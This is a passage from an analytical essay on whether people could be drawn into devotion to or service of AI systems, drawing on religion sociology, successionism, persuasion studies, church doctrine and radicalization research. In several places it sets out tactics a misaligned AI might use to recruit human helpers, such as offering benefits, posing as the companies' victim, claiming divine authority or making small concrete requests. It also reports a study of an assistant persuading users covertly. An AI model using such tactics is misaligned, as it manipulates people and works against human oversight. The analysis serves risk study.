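| 13% a year (Latter-day Saints, 1835–1845) | About 6,900 | About 50 years |
| 40% a year | About 57,900 | About 18 years |

Tiny groups can grow much faster than this for a while. The Latter-day Saints went from six members to 280 in under nine months, mainly because a preacher in Ohio converted and brought more than a hundred of his congregation with him. Moon's American following grew from five converts to more than 150 in about four years. But members eventually run out of friends to recruit, so an AI church's first few years would be a poor guide to its later growth. A chatbot's users shouldn't be counted as members either, since an app can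 gain millions of users in a month because using it commits them to nothing.

Practical benefits can help a religion spread. In the 1840s the Latter-day Saints grew largely because of their mission to Britain, where six in ten of all members lived by 1850. Many converts were desperately poor and hoped to emigrate to the United States, and the church chartered ships and later lent people the fare. Stark thinks few of them were cynical opportunists, and reports that those who emigrated became models of devotion. An AI system with real powers might win followers in the same way, by curing someone's illness or making them money, and people who joined for these benefits might stay because they had come to believe.

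### Stark's conditions for success

*Why religious movements succeed or fail* (Stark, 1996) sets out ten propositions to explain why a few movements succeed when most fail. Three of them are especially relevant to AI.

One theory is that a new religion should keep as much as possible of what its recruits already believe. A Christian who becomes a Latter-day Saint can keep the Bible and add the Book of Mormon, whereas one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to adopt different scriptures. By this reasoning, most Christians and Muslims would be hard to convert to worship of an AI god, but a programmer who grew up on science fiction and already expects superintelligence would have fewer beliefs to change. Mormon transhumanists should recruit more easily within their own church than Way of the Future would have, since they keep the church's God.

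Such movements are also more likely to succeed if their doctrines are hard to test. Worship of an existing AI system is easy to test, because followers can watch the system get a simple fact wrong. They can also watch it solve problems that defeat human experts, which no spirit medium can offer. Belief in a god that nobody has built yet is harder to discredit, and so is belief in the "will of the universe" in e/acc, which can be made to fit whatever happens.

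Stark also thought that a movement should be strict, but not too strict. Demands such as giving up alcohol or donating a tenth of one's income put off people who want the benefits of membership without contributing. Those who remain are more committed, which makes belonging more rewarding for everyone. As evidence, Stark compared 239 Latter-day Saints who attended church weekly with 191 who attended less often. Among the weekly attenders, 91% identified strongly with their faith and none smoked. Among the others, 25% identified strongly and 33% smoked. This shows how much commitment varies within a church, but not that strict rules increase commitment, because devout people would probably attend and obey more anyway.

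Neither e/acc nor Way of the Future is known to have asked much of its supporters. If Stark is right about strictness, such movements should attract many casual followers and few devoted ones.

Stark's remaining propositions cover topics such as organization, volunteers, friendship networks and raising children in the faith. *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) applies the theory to another fast-growing group. Explaining known successes is easier than predicting new ones, so the theory is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. The AI churches so far have very few of the items on it.

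### When the prediction fails

The best-known study of what happens to believers after a failed prediction is probably wrong about the group it describes. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when nothing happened, the most committed members believed more firmly than ever and began recruiting eagerly. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts, and argued that winning converts helped relieve it.

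In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Martin's aliens had told her to spread the news, and one of her main followers, the doctor Charles Laughead, lost his university job for promoting her teachings. The group broke up soon after the prediction failed. By 1955 Martin was telling a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to collect her physically.

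The researchers had also influenced what they claimed to observe. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status, and he encouraged them. On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed them to admit it was wrong and walked out, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin did not write the message that supposedly saved the group's faith until after this. It said that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

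Some of the believers' wider faith survived. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954, and that flaws in one study do not refute the theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly agrees that they went on believing in aliens. Martin attracted new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 books of her teachings, none of which defends the failed prophecy. She seems to have dropped the prediction but kept the beliefs that led to it.

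Other cases also suggest that failed predictions harm movements. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i splinter group after their predicted apocalypses did not happen found no surge in recruiting, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed, although their organization survived. Influential reviews had concluded that most groups survive failed predictions. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues instead that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that scholars had overlooked this because surviving groups are easier to find. He also argues that groups do better when their predictions come from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's personal revelations. His conclusions rest on fairly few cases, but Stark also wrote in 1998 that failed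 prophecies usually harm a movement.

By analogy, a small AI church whose founder announced a date for the machine god's arrival would probably not last long after that date. Successionists face less of this risk because they can say that superintelligence is late, and recent progress in AI makes this easy to believe.

Worshippers of an existing model face a different danger, because its developer can change its personality or withdraw it. The closest parallel may be the loss of a prophet. After a mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saints, in 1844, some of his followers joined rival leaders and others drifted away, but most of the church's leaders stayed and the main body followed Brigham Young to Utah. Scattered chatbot users would have no such leaders to organize them, but if the model's weights were public, they could keep a copy running themselves.

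### Ideas that relieve a tension

Successionism has no church, so its spread may depend less on recruiters than on the idea's appeal. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that people constantly recombine old ideas, and that the combinations that relieve a widespread discomfort tend to catch on. AI causes several kinds of discomfort. Some people fear what they are building, while others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete or can't bear to think about extinction. Many have also learned to associate technology with progress and would like to be on the winning side.

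The belief that AI should replace humanity relieves all of this by letting people who build AI see themselves as heroes and human extinction as passing the world on to an heir. Kulveit points out that the belief can draw on attitudes and ideas people already hold: disgust at human cruelty, the fight against prejudice, the image of AIs as children, and the idea that history has a direction.

AI systems could help to spread successionism. Kulveit expects that, without moderation, the chatbot personas that survive will be those that claim to be conscious or form close bonds with users, because people then protect them and give them resources. But companies train their models to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious, so Kulveit thinks AI systems will mostly promote milder ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI, or moral concern for AI. These ideas could still make successionism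 more appealing.

This is a plausible explanation of why someone might welcome the idea, but Kulveit presents no data on how many people have. He also acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. An AI developer can also feel better by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is best for responsible people to build the technology first. A reader objected that someone could write a very similar essay about why belief in AI risk spreads, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit accepted that more examples would have helped. The essay explains how successionism might gain what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts, but not why any of them would risk prison for it.

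### How persuasive are chatbots?

Two large studies published in 2026 measured how well AI systems change people's minds. In one, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

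The AI's advantage over debaters seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

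When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot hides its purpose. They paid 3,160 Americans to use a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

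That single conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect, although a broader measure of opinion showed a very small shift. The main obstacle was lack of opportunity, since the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the group never encountered it. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it. A determined company might achieve more, since the assistant's instructions were deliberately restrained.

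Changing someone's view of a policy, even by 21 points, is much less than converting them. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and participants could change their answers without giving anything up. Moon's followers gave up their homes, their wages and sometimes their families, and accepted a new explanation of everything that happened to them. They also needed other believers around them to keep believing, whereas Hackenburg's participants had one short conversation and mostly drifted back to their earlier views. A committed helper of an AI system would also have to act against other people and accept the consequences.

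Neither study tested the conditions under which conversion to an AI's cause seems most likely. A hidden persuader can act only when its subject comes up, but someone who already suspects that a chatbot is divine may raise that subject every day. That person might choose to talk to it for hours at a time, for months, which would be much closer to living with Miss Lee than to a 14-minute chat about policy.

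## What do established religions teach about treating AI as a god or moral authority?

Most people already have a religion, so if Stark is right that new faiths grow by keeping what recruits already believe, established religions have some influence over how far devotion to AI can spread. Jewish, Christian and Muslim authorities have clear grounds for forbidding the worship of an AI system. Many Hindus and Buddhists think about sacred objects in a way that makes it harder to ask whether such worship is forbidden. Many believers already ask chatbots for spiritual advice, which is a separate issue from worship. Most authorities who have addressed the use of AI for religious or moral guidance allow some of it but insist that a person must make the decision.

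Someone who would never pray to a machine may still do whatever it recommends, and obedience would be more useful than prayer to an AI system looking for helpers. Marta, the dispatcher who wanted AI minds to outlast human ones, didn't worship anything, so a rule against idols would not have stopped her. A conviction that human worth doesn't depend on ability might have stopped her.

### Catholic teaching on idols and moral agents

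The most detailed Catholic treatment is *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. It condemns putting "an artifact of human making" in God's place as idolatry, which the Bible forbids. The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. But since people design AI, train it on human writing and keep it running, the Vatican concludes that anyone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work."

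This objection would probably not have persuaded Levandowski, who meant by "god" only a vastly superior intelligence. Catholics mean the creator of everything, which a made thing can't become however intelligent it is, so progress in AI can't weaken their basic objection. The claim that AI is only "a pale reflection of humanity" is more vulnerable to progress, since a system that far surpassed its makers would look less like a reflection of them.

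The Vatican teaches that a machine cannot be a moral agent because it cannot decide freely, accept the consequences or listen to conscience, as a human being can. People who use AI for a task and follow its results therefore remain responsible for the power they have delegated. On this view, a Catholic may ask a chatbot for facts or arguments but cannot excuse an act by saying that the chatbot recommended it. The Vatican adds that the "wisdom of the heart" people need to judge well "cannot be sought from machines."

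This reasoning applies better to obedient AI than to misaligned AI, because the Vatican assumes that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned them. The note concedes that people may lose some control as systems learn more independently. It also says the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", though it describes malicious users as the more pressing danger.

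The passage on human dignity is the most relevant to successionism. The Vatican holds that a person's worth comes from being created in God's image and does not depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has as much worth as a brilliant scientist. Anyone who accepts this will reject Faggella's inference that greater capability means greater moral value. But the premise is theological, so someone who doesn't believe in God would need a different reason to reject that inference, such as Vallor's or Bernard Williams's.

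Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). An encyclical is a pope's own teaching letter, so it carries more authority than the note Vatican departments issued under Francis. It also places AI within the church's tradition of social teaching. Leo had already made this connection in May 2025, when he said that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) responded to the Industrial Revolution, and that AI posed new challenges of the same sort.

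Chris Olah, a cofounder of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican. He said that questions about right and wrong in AI "are not questions a lab can answer" and that religious traditions had considered such questions for millennia, according to *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026).

### Protestants and the sufficiency of Scripture

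Protestants have no pope, so each denomination speaks for itself. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took an early position in June 2023, when delegates to its annual meeting approved the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The resolution rules out AI as a rival to God by declaring that no technology can "usurp the sovereignty and power of God." It also rules out AI as an independent moral authority by affirming that the Bible is "more than sufficient" for any ethical question people face now or in the future. The delegates expected AI to surpass human ability in some ways but denied that this would affect human worth.

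The denomination's ethics commission, the ERLC, applies these principles to ordinary church life in *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for congregations. It considers a group of new pastors who have other jobs and little time to write sermons. One uses AI to outline a passage and explain difficult verses. Another knows a pastor who preaches AI drafts after light editing. The commission considers it generally unwise and unethical to let AI replace sermon preparation, because studying the text is supposed to change the preacher as well as inform the congregation. It also warns that AI systems make mistakes and that their training may favor interpretations Baptists reject. It allows pastors to use AI as one tool among several after they have studied and prayed.

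In June 2026 the Southern Baptists approved a related resolution on the physical gathering of the church, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). The resolution doesn't mention AI by name. The text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) accepts digital tools as aids but denies that they can replace "the personal ministry of pastors and members", and it reserves baptism and the Lord's Supper for people who meet in person. A church that existed only in conversations with a chatbot would not meet these requirements, even if everything the chatbot taught was orthodox.

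More liberal denominations have worried less about idolatry than about what happens to believers who let a machine pray and study for them. Members of the Episcopal Church, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the United Methodist Church, which together have more than 12 million members, discussed this at a summit in Nashville (Deseret News, 2026). The theme was "Human Agency" (UM News, *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI*, 2026). The Presbyterians had approved their first policy on AI, "The Algorithm and the Almighty", that summer. Delegates strengthened its limits on generative AI in ministry after an amendment led by the assembly's young adult advisers (Richardson, *GA 227 At A Glance*, 2026).

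These churches disagree on how far to welcome AI, though none of their positions allows worshipping it. In *AI*, a survey of church statements for a conservative Christian advocacy group, Mobley (2025) describes the United Methodists' attitude as positive overall. He finds no public statement from two conservative denominations, the Anglican Church in North America and the Presbyterian Church in America. Bartholomew, the senior patriarch of Eastern Orthodoxy, sees both great promise and massive risks in AI. Lacey (2026), in *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, urges Black churches to help develop AI so that it does not exclude their communities.

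### Why a cleverer machine could not overrule the rabbis

Jewish law calls forbidden worship *avodah zarah*, or "foreign service." It is one of three sins, along with murder and forbidden sexual relations, that a Jew should normally die rather than commit. The Mishnah, a collection of laws compiled by rabbis around the year 200, defines it mainly by what people do. The most serious offenses include sacrificing to an idol, burning incense to it, bowing down to it, and telling it "You are my god." Kissing or washing an idol is less serious. The worship ceremonies that Levandowski planned might well have fallen under this law, but asking a chatbot for advice does not, even if someone does it often.

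Maimonides, a medieval codifier of Jewish law, wrote that idolatry began when people honored the stars as God's servants, believing that God wanted them to. Later generations kept honoring the stars but forgot God. A believer who started by treating an AI system as God's instrument could similarly come to worship the system itself.

A famous story in the Talmud, the rabbis' later discussion of the Mishnah, explains why superior knowledge would not give an AI system authority over Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. He answers every objection, but they will not give way, so he calls for signs that he is right. A carob tree leaps out of the ground, a stream flows backward, and a voice from heaven announces that he is correct. Rabbi Joshua quotes Deuteronomy in reply, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. God gave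 the law to human beings, so they have to decide what it requires by their own procedures. An AI system that out-argued every living rabbi would have at most Eliezer's standing, and the majority could still overrule it.

No single body issues rulings for all Jews. In the early 18th century Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem, an artificial man brought to life by mystical means, could not count toward the ten people needed for communal prayer. In 2019 the law committee of American Conservative Judaism approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines, which holds people responsible for what the machines do. Many Orthodox rabbis accept AI as a way to search an enormous legal literature, but maintain that whoever issues a ruling must also know the person who asked, have trained under a teacher and answer for the result. A system could eventually learn a great deal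 about the person asking, but could not easily acquire the standing to answer for a ruling, because that standing depends on whom a community will accept.

### When obedience counts as worship

In Islam the gravest sin is *shirk*, which means associating anything with God, whether by worshipping it or by crediting it with powers that belong to God alone. Praying to an AI system would clearly be *shirk*. According to the Quran, God will not forgive this sin, though scholars take that to apply only to people who die without repenting.

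Islamic tradition also connects worship with obedience. The Quran accuses some Jews and Christians of taking their scholars and monks as lords beside God. According to a well-known report, Adi ibn Hatim, a convert from Christianity, objected that Christians had not worshipped their clergy. Muhammad replied that they had worshipped the clergy by following them in permitting what God had forbidden and forbidding what God had permitted. A Muslim who let an AI system decide what was right, against God's law, might therefore commit shirk without any ritual. Many scholars limit this to people who believe that someone other than God is entitled to change the law. In their view, a person who follows bad advice while knowing it is wrong has committed a sin, but not shirk.

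Muslims ordinarily take religious questions to muftis, scholars qualified to give legal opinions called fatwas. At a 2023 meeting, scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian organization with tens of millions of followers, decided that Muslims may not rely on AI's answers as religious guidance because nothing guarantees that they are correct. Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, devoted an international conference in August 2025 to training muftis for the age of AI. Its leaders want muftis to use AI but not be replaced by it. Dubai's religious affairs department was more willing to automate, and in 2019 it launched a "virtual" fatwa service that answered a limited range of questions about prayer.

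These positions differ less than they seem to, because questions about how to pray often have settled answers that a machine can repeat, while a question about whether to leave a violent husband depends on facts that the mufti has to draw out and weigh. The Indonesian objection is partly about reliability, so it would weaken if AI systems became more accurate than most scholars, but an objection based on who is entitled to interpret God's law would remain.

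### Sacred images and robot priests

The Vatican's objection that people made AI would not be decisive for many Hindus, who pray before images, or *murtis*, that they know a sculptor carved. Worshippers commonly believe that a deity becomes present in the image after a priest performs a rite called *prana pratishtha*, the establishing of life. A human-made object can therefore be holy, but without the rite a statue is just a statue. By this reasoning, greater intelligence would not make an AI system more divine.

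Hinduism has no central authority, and Hindus disagree about worshipping images. The Arya Samaj, a reform movement founded in 1875, rejects the practice. Many other Hindus honor their tools once a year at a festival called Ayudha Puja, garlanding trucks, lathes and computers. Someone who blesses a laptop at the festival does not feel bound to obey it, so it would be a mistake to count such people as AI worshippers.

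Machines have also performed rituals in place of priests. At a 2017 festival in the Indian city of Pune, a robotic arm waved a lamp before an image of the god Ganesha. Nobody was worshipping the robot itself. The anthropologist Holly Walters has described reactions to such machines ranging from pride in Indian engineering to fear that they will push people out of their own rituals.

Obedience is a greater concern when a chatbot speaks as a god. In 2023 developers in India released several chatbots that answered as Krishna, drawing on the Bhagavad Gita, a scripture in which Krishna urges a reluctant warrior to fight. The technology magazine Rest of World tested them and found that some condoned killing in defense of *dharma*, or sacred duty. Hindus have argued for centuries over how to read those verses, and many, including Gandhi, took the battle as an allegory of a person's inner struggle.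 The chatbots presented one reading as the word of a god, with no teacher present to question it.

Buddhists disagree as much as Hindus do, and many of them do not regard the Buddha as a god. Since 2019 the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto has used a robot called Mindar to preach sermons in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Tensho Goto, a senior monk there, has said that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path, not believing in a god, so it does not matter much whether a machine or a piece of wood represents Kannon. The robot delivered a sermon that people had written and was not a modern language model.

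In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared people's responses to human and robot preachers at Kodaiji and at a Taoist temple in Singapore. They also tested how American Christians reacted to a sermon they believed an AI had written. People generally found the machines less credible and showed less religious commitment afterward. Jackson and colleagues think believers trust preachers who visibly make sacrifices for their faith, which a robot cannot do. A chatbot that seemed to suffer for its beliefs might do better, but they did not test one.

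Buddhist teaching offers little support for obeying an AI system. In a much-quoted discourse, the Buddha tells a people called the Kalamas not to accept a claim merely because it comes from scripture, tradition or a respected teacher. But some Buddhists are more open than the Vatican to the idea that a machine could have a mind. The Dalai Lama has told scientists that he could not rule out a computer becoming the basis for a stream of consciousness. If one did, Buddhists would owe it compassion, as they would any being that can suffer, but that would not be a reason to let it harm others.

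### Believers who expect God to work through machines

Some religious people see advanced AI as part of God's plan. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit whom Theta Noir claims as a forerunner, thought evolution was moving toward an "Omega Point", a final unity he identified with Christ. He believed human minds were already joining in a layer of shared thought around the planet, with help from early computers, among other things. His superiors kept him from publishing his main religious works during his lifetime, and in 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics about errors in them, though later popes have quoted him with approval.

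Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, is the best known of his present-day followers to write about AI. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), she presents AI as a continuation of evolution that could deepen people's relationships with one another, and argues that it needs religion to guide it. She criticizes transhumanists who want to perfect or preserve the individual self.

Teilhard and Sutton both describe a universe that advances in stages, but they differ over what happens to people. Teilhard insisted that "union differentiates", meaning that real unity makes each person more fully themselves. An AI system that absorbed or removed people would violate that principle. A careless follower might still forget the principle while believing that history is moving toward Christ, particularly if the AI system described its own growth as the next step.

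Latter-day Saints traditionally teach that human beings can become like God. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which was founded in 2006 and is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, affirm that science and technology are among the means God has provided for this, and for resurrection and the renewal of the world. They want people to be exalted according to their own wills and laws, "to the extent they are not oppressive," a condition an AI system would break by seizing power.

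Lincoln Cannon, one of its founders, has also developed an argument for trusting very powerful beings. In simplified form it runs like this:

1. Humanity will not become extinct before it develops into something superhuman.
2. A superhuman civilization would put enormous destructive power in many hands, and would probably destroy itself unless its members were more compassionate than people are now.
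3. Such a civilization would probably create many worlds like this one.
4. Therefore, compassionate superhumans probably exist already, and probably created this world.

Cannon accepts the first step as a matter of faith. The second step, which matters most for AI, gives a reason to expect compassion among beings that have long survived while each could destroy the others. A single new AI system has no such history, and it might keep all the destructive power for itself. The argument therefore doesn't support trusting one, although someone who remembered only the claim that superhumans are kind might think it did.

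The church is more cautious than the association. In 2024, it announced principles for its own use of AI, including that AI should support the connection between God and his children and not supplant it.

### Would such teaching reduce support for an AI system?

Official doctrine matters only as far as members know and follow it. Richard Land, who led the Southern Baptists' ethics commission from 1988 to 2013, explained in The Christian Post (2023) that the convention's resolutions do not bind any individual or institution, but he considers them a serious indicator of what Southern Baptists agree on at the time. Pastors think churches need guidelines on AI, but few churches have them, according to a report from the Christian polling firm Barna Group carried by Baptist Message.

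Surveys suggest that believers are more likely to disapprove of AI in religion than to avoid it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Later that year, Barna found that about three in ten American adults considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's, and practicing Christians were no less likely than others to think so. Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports more recent Barna figures showing that most pastors and practicing Christians worry that AI will replace God but use it anyway.

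A person may consistently think AI advice is bad for religion in general and still ask a chatbot to explain a difficult psalm. Using AI is not a step toward worship either, since a pastor may need it only for the church newsletter. The finding about trust is more significant, because someone who rates a chatbot's advice as highly as a pastor's has begun to treat it as a moral authority. However, the surveys measured opinions, not whether anyone had acted on a chatbot's advice against their own judgment or their church's teaching.

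The companies' approach to religion could strengthen that authority. Fauria describes AI developers seeking out faith leaders to help make their models moral, and quotes Altman's wish for ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects that religions are not sets of rules that a company can extract and combine. He thinks the method would favor some traditions and distort others, especially those based more on practice than on stated belief. A chatbot trained this way might sound pious to almost everyone without having a community that could correct it.

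Church opposition to AI became much more visible in the autumn of 2026. In the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) reported that pastors' hostility was becoming a political risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. He described a sermon in which Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and connected AI with the end times in the Book of Revelation. In roughly 50 years of preaching, Hutchinson had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. Catholic bishops talked to the industry as well as criticizing it. Crux's *‘Urgent need to address dangers’* (2026) reported a September meeting between representatives of the American bishops and people working in AI.

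Hostility to AI companies doesn't necessarily lead people to resist an AI system. Some of the anger that Higgins describes concerns data centers and surveillance cameras, and churchgoers who want the technology to benefit more than a few billionaires are objecting to its owners. An AI system in need of help could try to exploit this by presenting itself as another of the companies' victims. WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) describes a more relevant statement, reported in December, in which more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders opposed giving AI the legal status of a person. People who accept their position would be harder to persuade that an AI system has rights worth fighting for.

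Part of that resistance depends on the claim that machines cannot be conscious or have feelings, which could become less convincing. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports Samuel's view that AI cannot be conscious as humans are, and the Vatican likewise denies that any AI application can feel empathy. Someone who sided with humans only because they believed machines feel nothing might change sides after months with a chatbot that seemed to have feelings. Teaching that bases human dignity on God's choice is less vulnerable, because it doesn't depend on what machines turn out to be like.

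Nobody has tested whether religious teaching makes people less willing to help an AI system against other humans. It would most plausibly affect people who belong to an active congregation, because they hear the teaching regularly and have friends outside the new movement, who in Lofland and Stark's study could keep a person from joining. It should have much less effect on people with no religion, who include many of the successionists and accelerationists most likely to sympathize with an AI system. Churches may therefore have the most influence on people who were already the least likely to help one.

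An AI system could also claim to speak for the God that people already worship, which would ask them to give up far less than worshipping the AI itself. The older religions have doctrines against this too. Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet, Catholics that public revelation ended with the apostles, and Southern Baptists that Scripture is sufficient. But these doctrines help only if a believer remembers them during a comforting conversation with an AI, and some churches have been relaxed about such conversations. Mobley describes a podcast, sponsored by the United Methodist Church, that devoted an episode to "Text with Jesus", an app whose chatbot answers as Christ. The hosts worried that the app took verses out of context, but the discussion, which another AI had scripted, was favorable.

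## How often does belief lead people to act?

Most people who hold an extreme belief never break the law for it. Psychologists who study terrorism estimate that about one in a hundred does, and some of their figures imply far fewer. Those who act often have something besides the belief, such as a friend who is already involved, a personal grievance or a leader nobody may contradict.

### Separate pyramids for opinion and action

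After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several researchers described the path to terrorism as a staircase on which a person's beliefs become steadily more extreme until the person turns to violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) separate opinion from action and give each its own pyramid, with the most people at the bottom.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
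|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to use violence for the cause | Breaks the law to attack civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but doesn't justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Bottom | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing |

A person can be at the top of the opinion pyramid and the bottom of the action pyramid, or the reverse, and can skip levels on either. Some people join a violent group without sharing its ideas because they love someone in it, want revenge or status, or need to escape their own problems. Far more people hold the ideas and do nothing. McCauley and Moskalenko point out that in one survey as many as 91% of college students reported having had homicidal thoughts, and hardly any of them will ever kill anyone.

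McCauley and Moskalenko's main evidence concerns Muslims in the United States and Britain, because most research after 2001 was about jihadist terrorism. At least 5% of those polled said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. From this, McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 50,000 adults in each country hold this view, compared with perhaps hundreds who took any violent action. They conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

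A later paper by the same psychologists has a lower figure. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) estimate that 75,000 American Muslims considered jihad a personal moral obligation, whereas researchers linked fewer than 100 to terrorism between 2016 and 2018, which is less than one in 750 over three years. The estimate of 75,000 is shaky. It is meant to be 3% of 2.15 million adults, which is actually 64,500. The poll they cite had only 211 respondents, so 3% is about six people, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%. Some of the six may not have been thinking of violence, since "jihad" can also mean an inner struggle. But even if the true share were 1%, fewer than one in 200 people with this belief would have acted.

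The same paper applies the method to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of Satan-worshipping pedophiles. In a 2020 poll, 17% of American adults agreed that such a group was trying to control politics and the media, which Moskalenko and McCauley project to 36 million people. By late February 2021, 56 QAnon followers had committed a crime for the cause, including those who stormed the US Capitol, or about one in 640,000 believers. However, people can believe that a cabal exists without feeling any duty to fight it, so the 36 million are not comparable with the 75,000. The choice of which believers to count changes the answer by a factor of more than 800. A poll that asked whether AI should inherit the future would resemble the QAnon poll, since people could agree without feeling obliged to act.

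Surveys of what people say they would do give conflicting results. A study of 331 Americans published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that belief in QAnon predicted willingness to break the law or use violence for one's group. But *Perceptions Versus Reality of QAnon Radicalization* (Burton and Moskalenko, 2023) found no significant difference in radical intentions between 113 QAnon supporters and 287 other people, although the others had expected the supporters to be much more radical. Both studies measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

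People who act on a doctrine do not seem to understand it better than those who don't. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a comparison of 58 terrorists inspired by al Qaeda with 28 radicals who had stayed nonviolent. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam, while the nonviolent radicals were more likely to have gone to university and joined political protests. Peer pressure and a code of honor that rewarded violence often drew the terrorists in. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone who has thought hard about Faggella's conditions for a worthy successor may be less dangerous than someone who is vaguely enthusiastic about the idea and has reckless friends.

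These rates probably underestimate how many believers would do a small favor for an AI system. Terrorism requires someone to kill strangers and usually to risk prison or death, whereas Marta, the dispatcher, only had to rent a server. People also need an opportunity to act. McCauley and Moskalenko mention Humam al-Balawi, who promoted jihad online for months but took no further action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. Few people who sympathize with AI have had a chance to help it against humans. An AI system could create that chance by sending a believer a specific, easy request.

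### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese movement that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the closest precedent for a religious group combining technical skill with a belief in world-ending change. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Shoko Asahara started it in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with 15 followers. He taught that the world was heading for a catastrophe, which Aum could prevent peacefully if enough people became enlightened.

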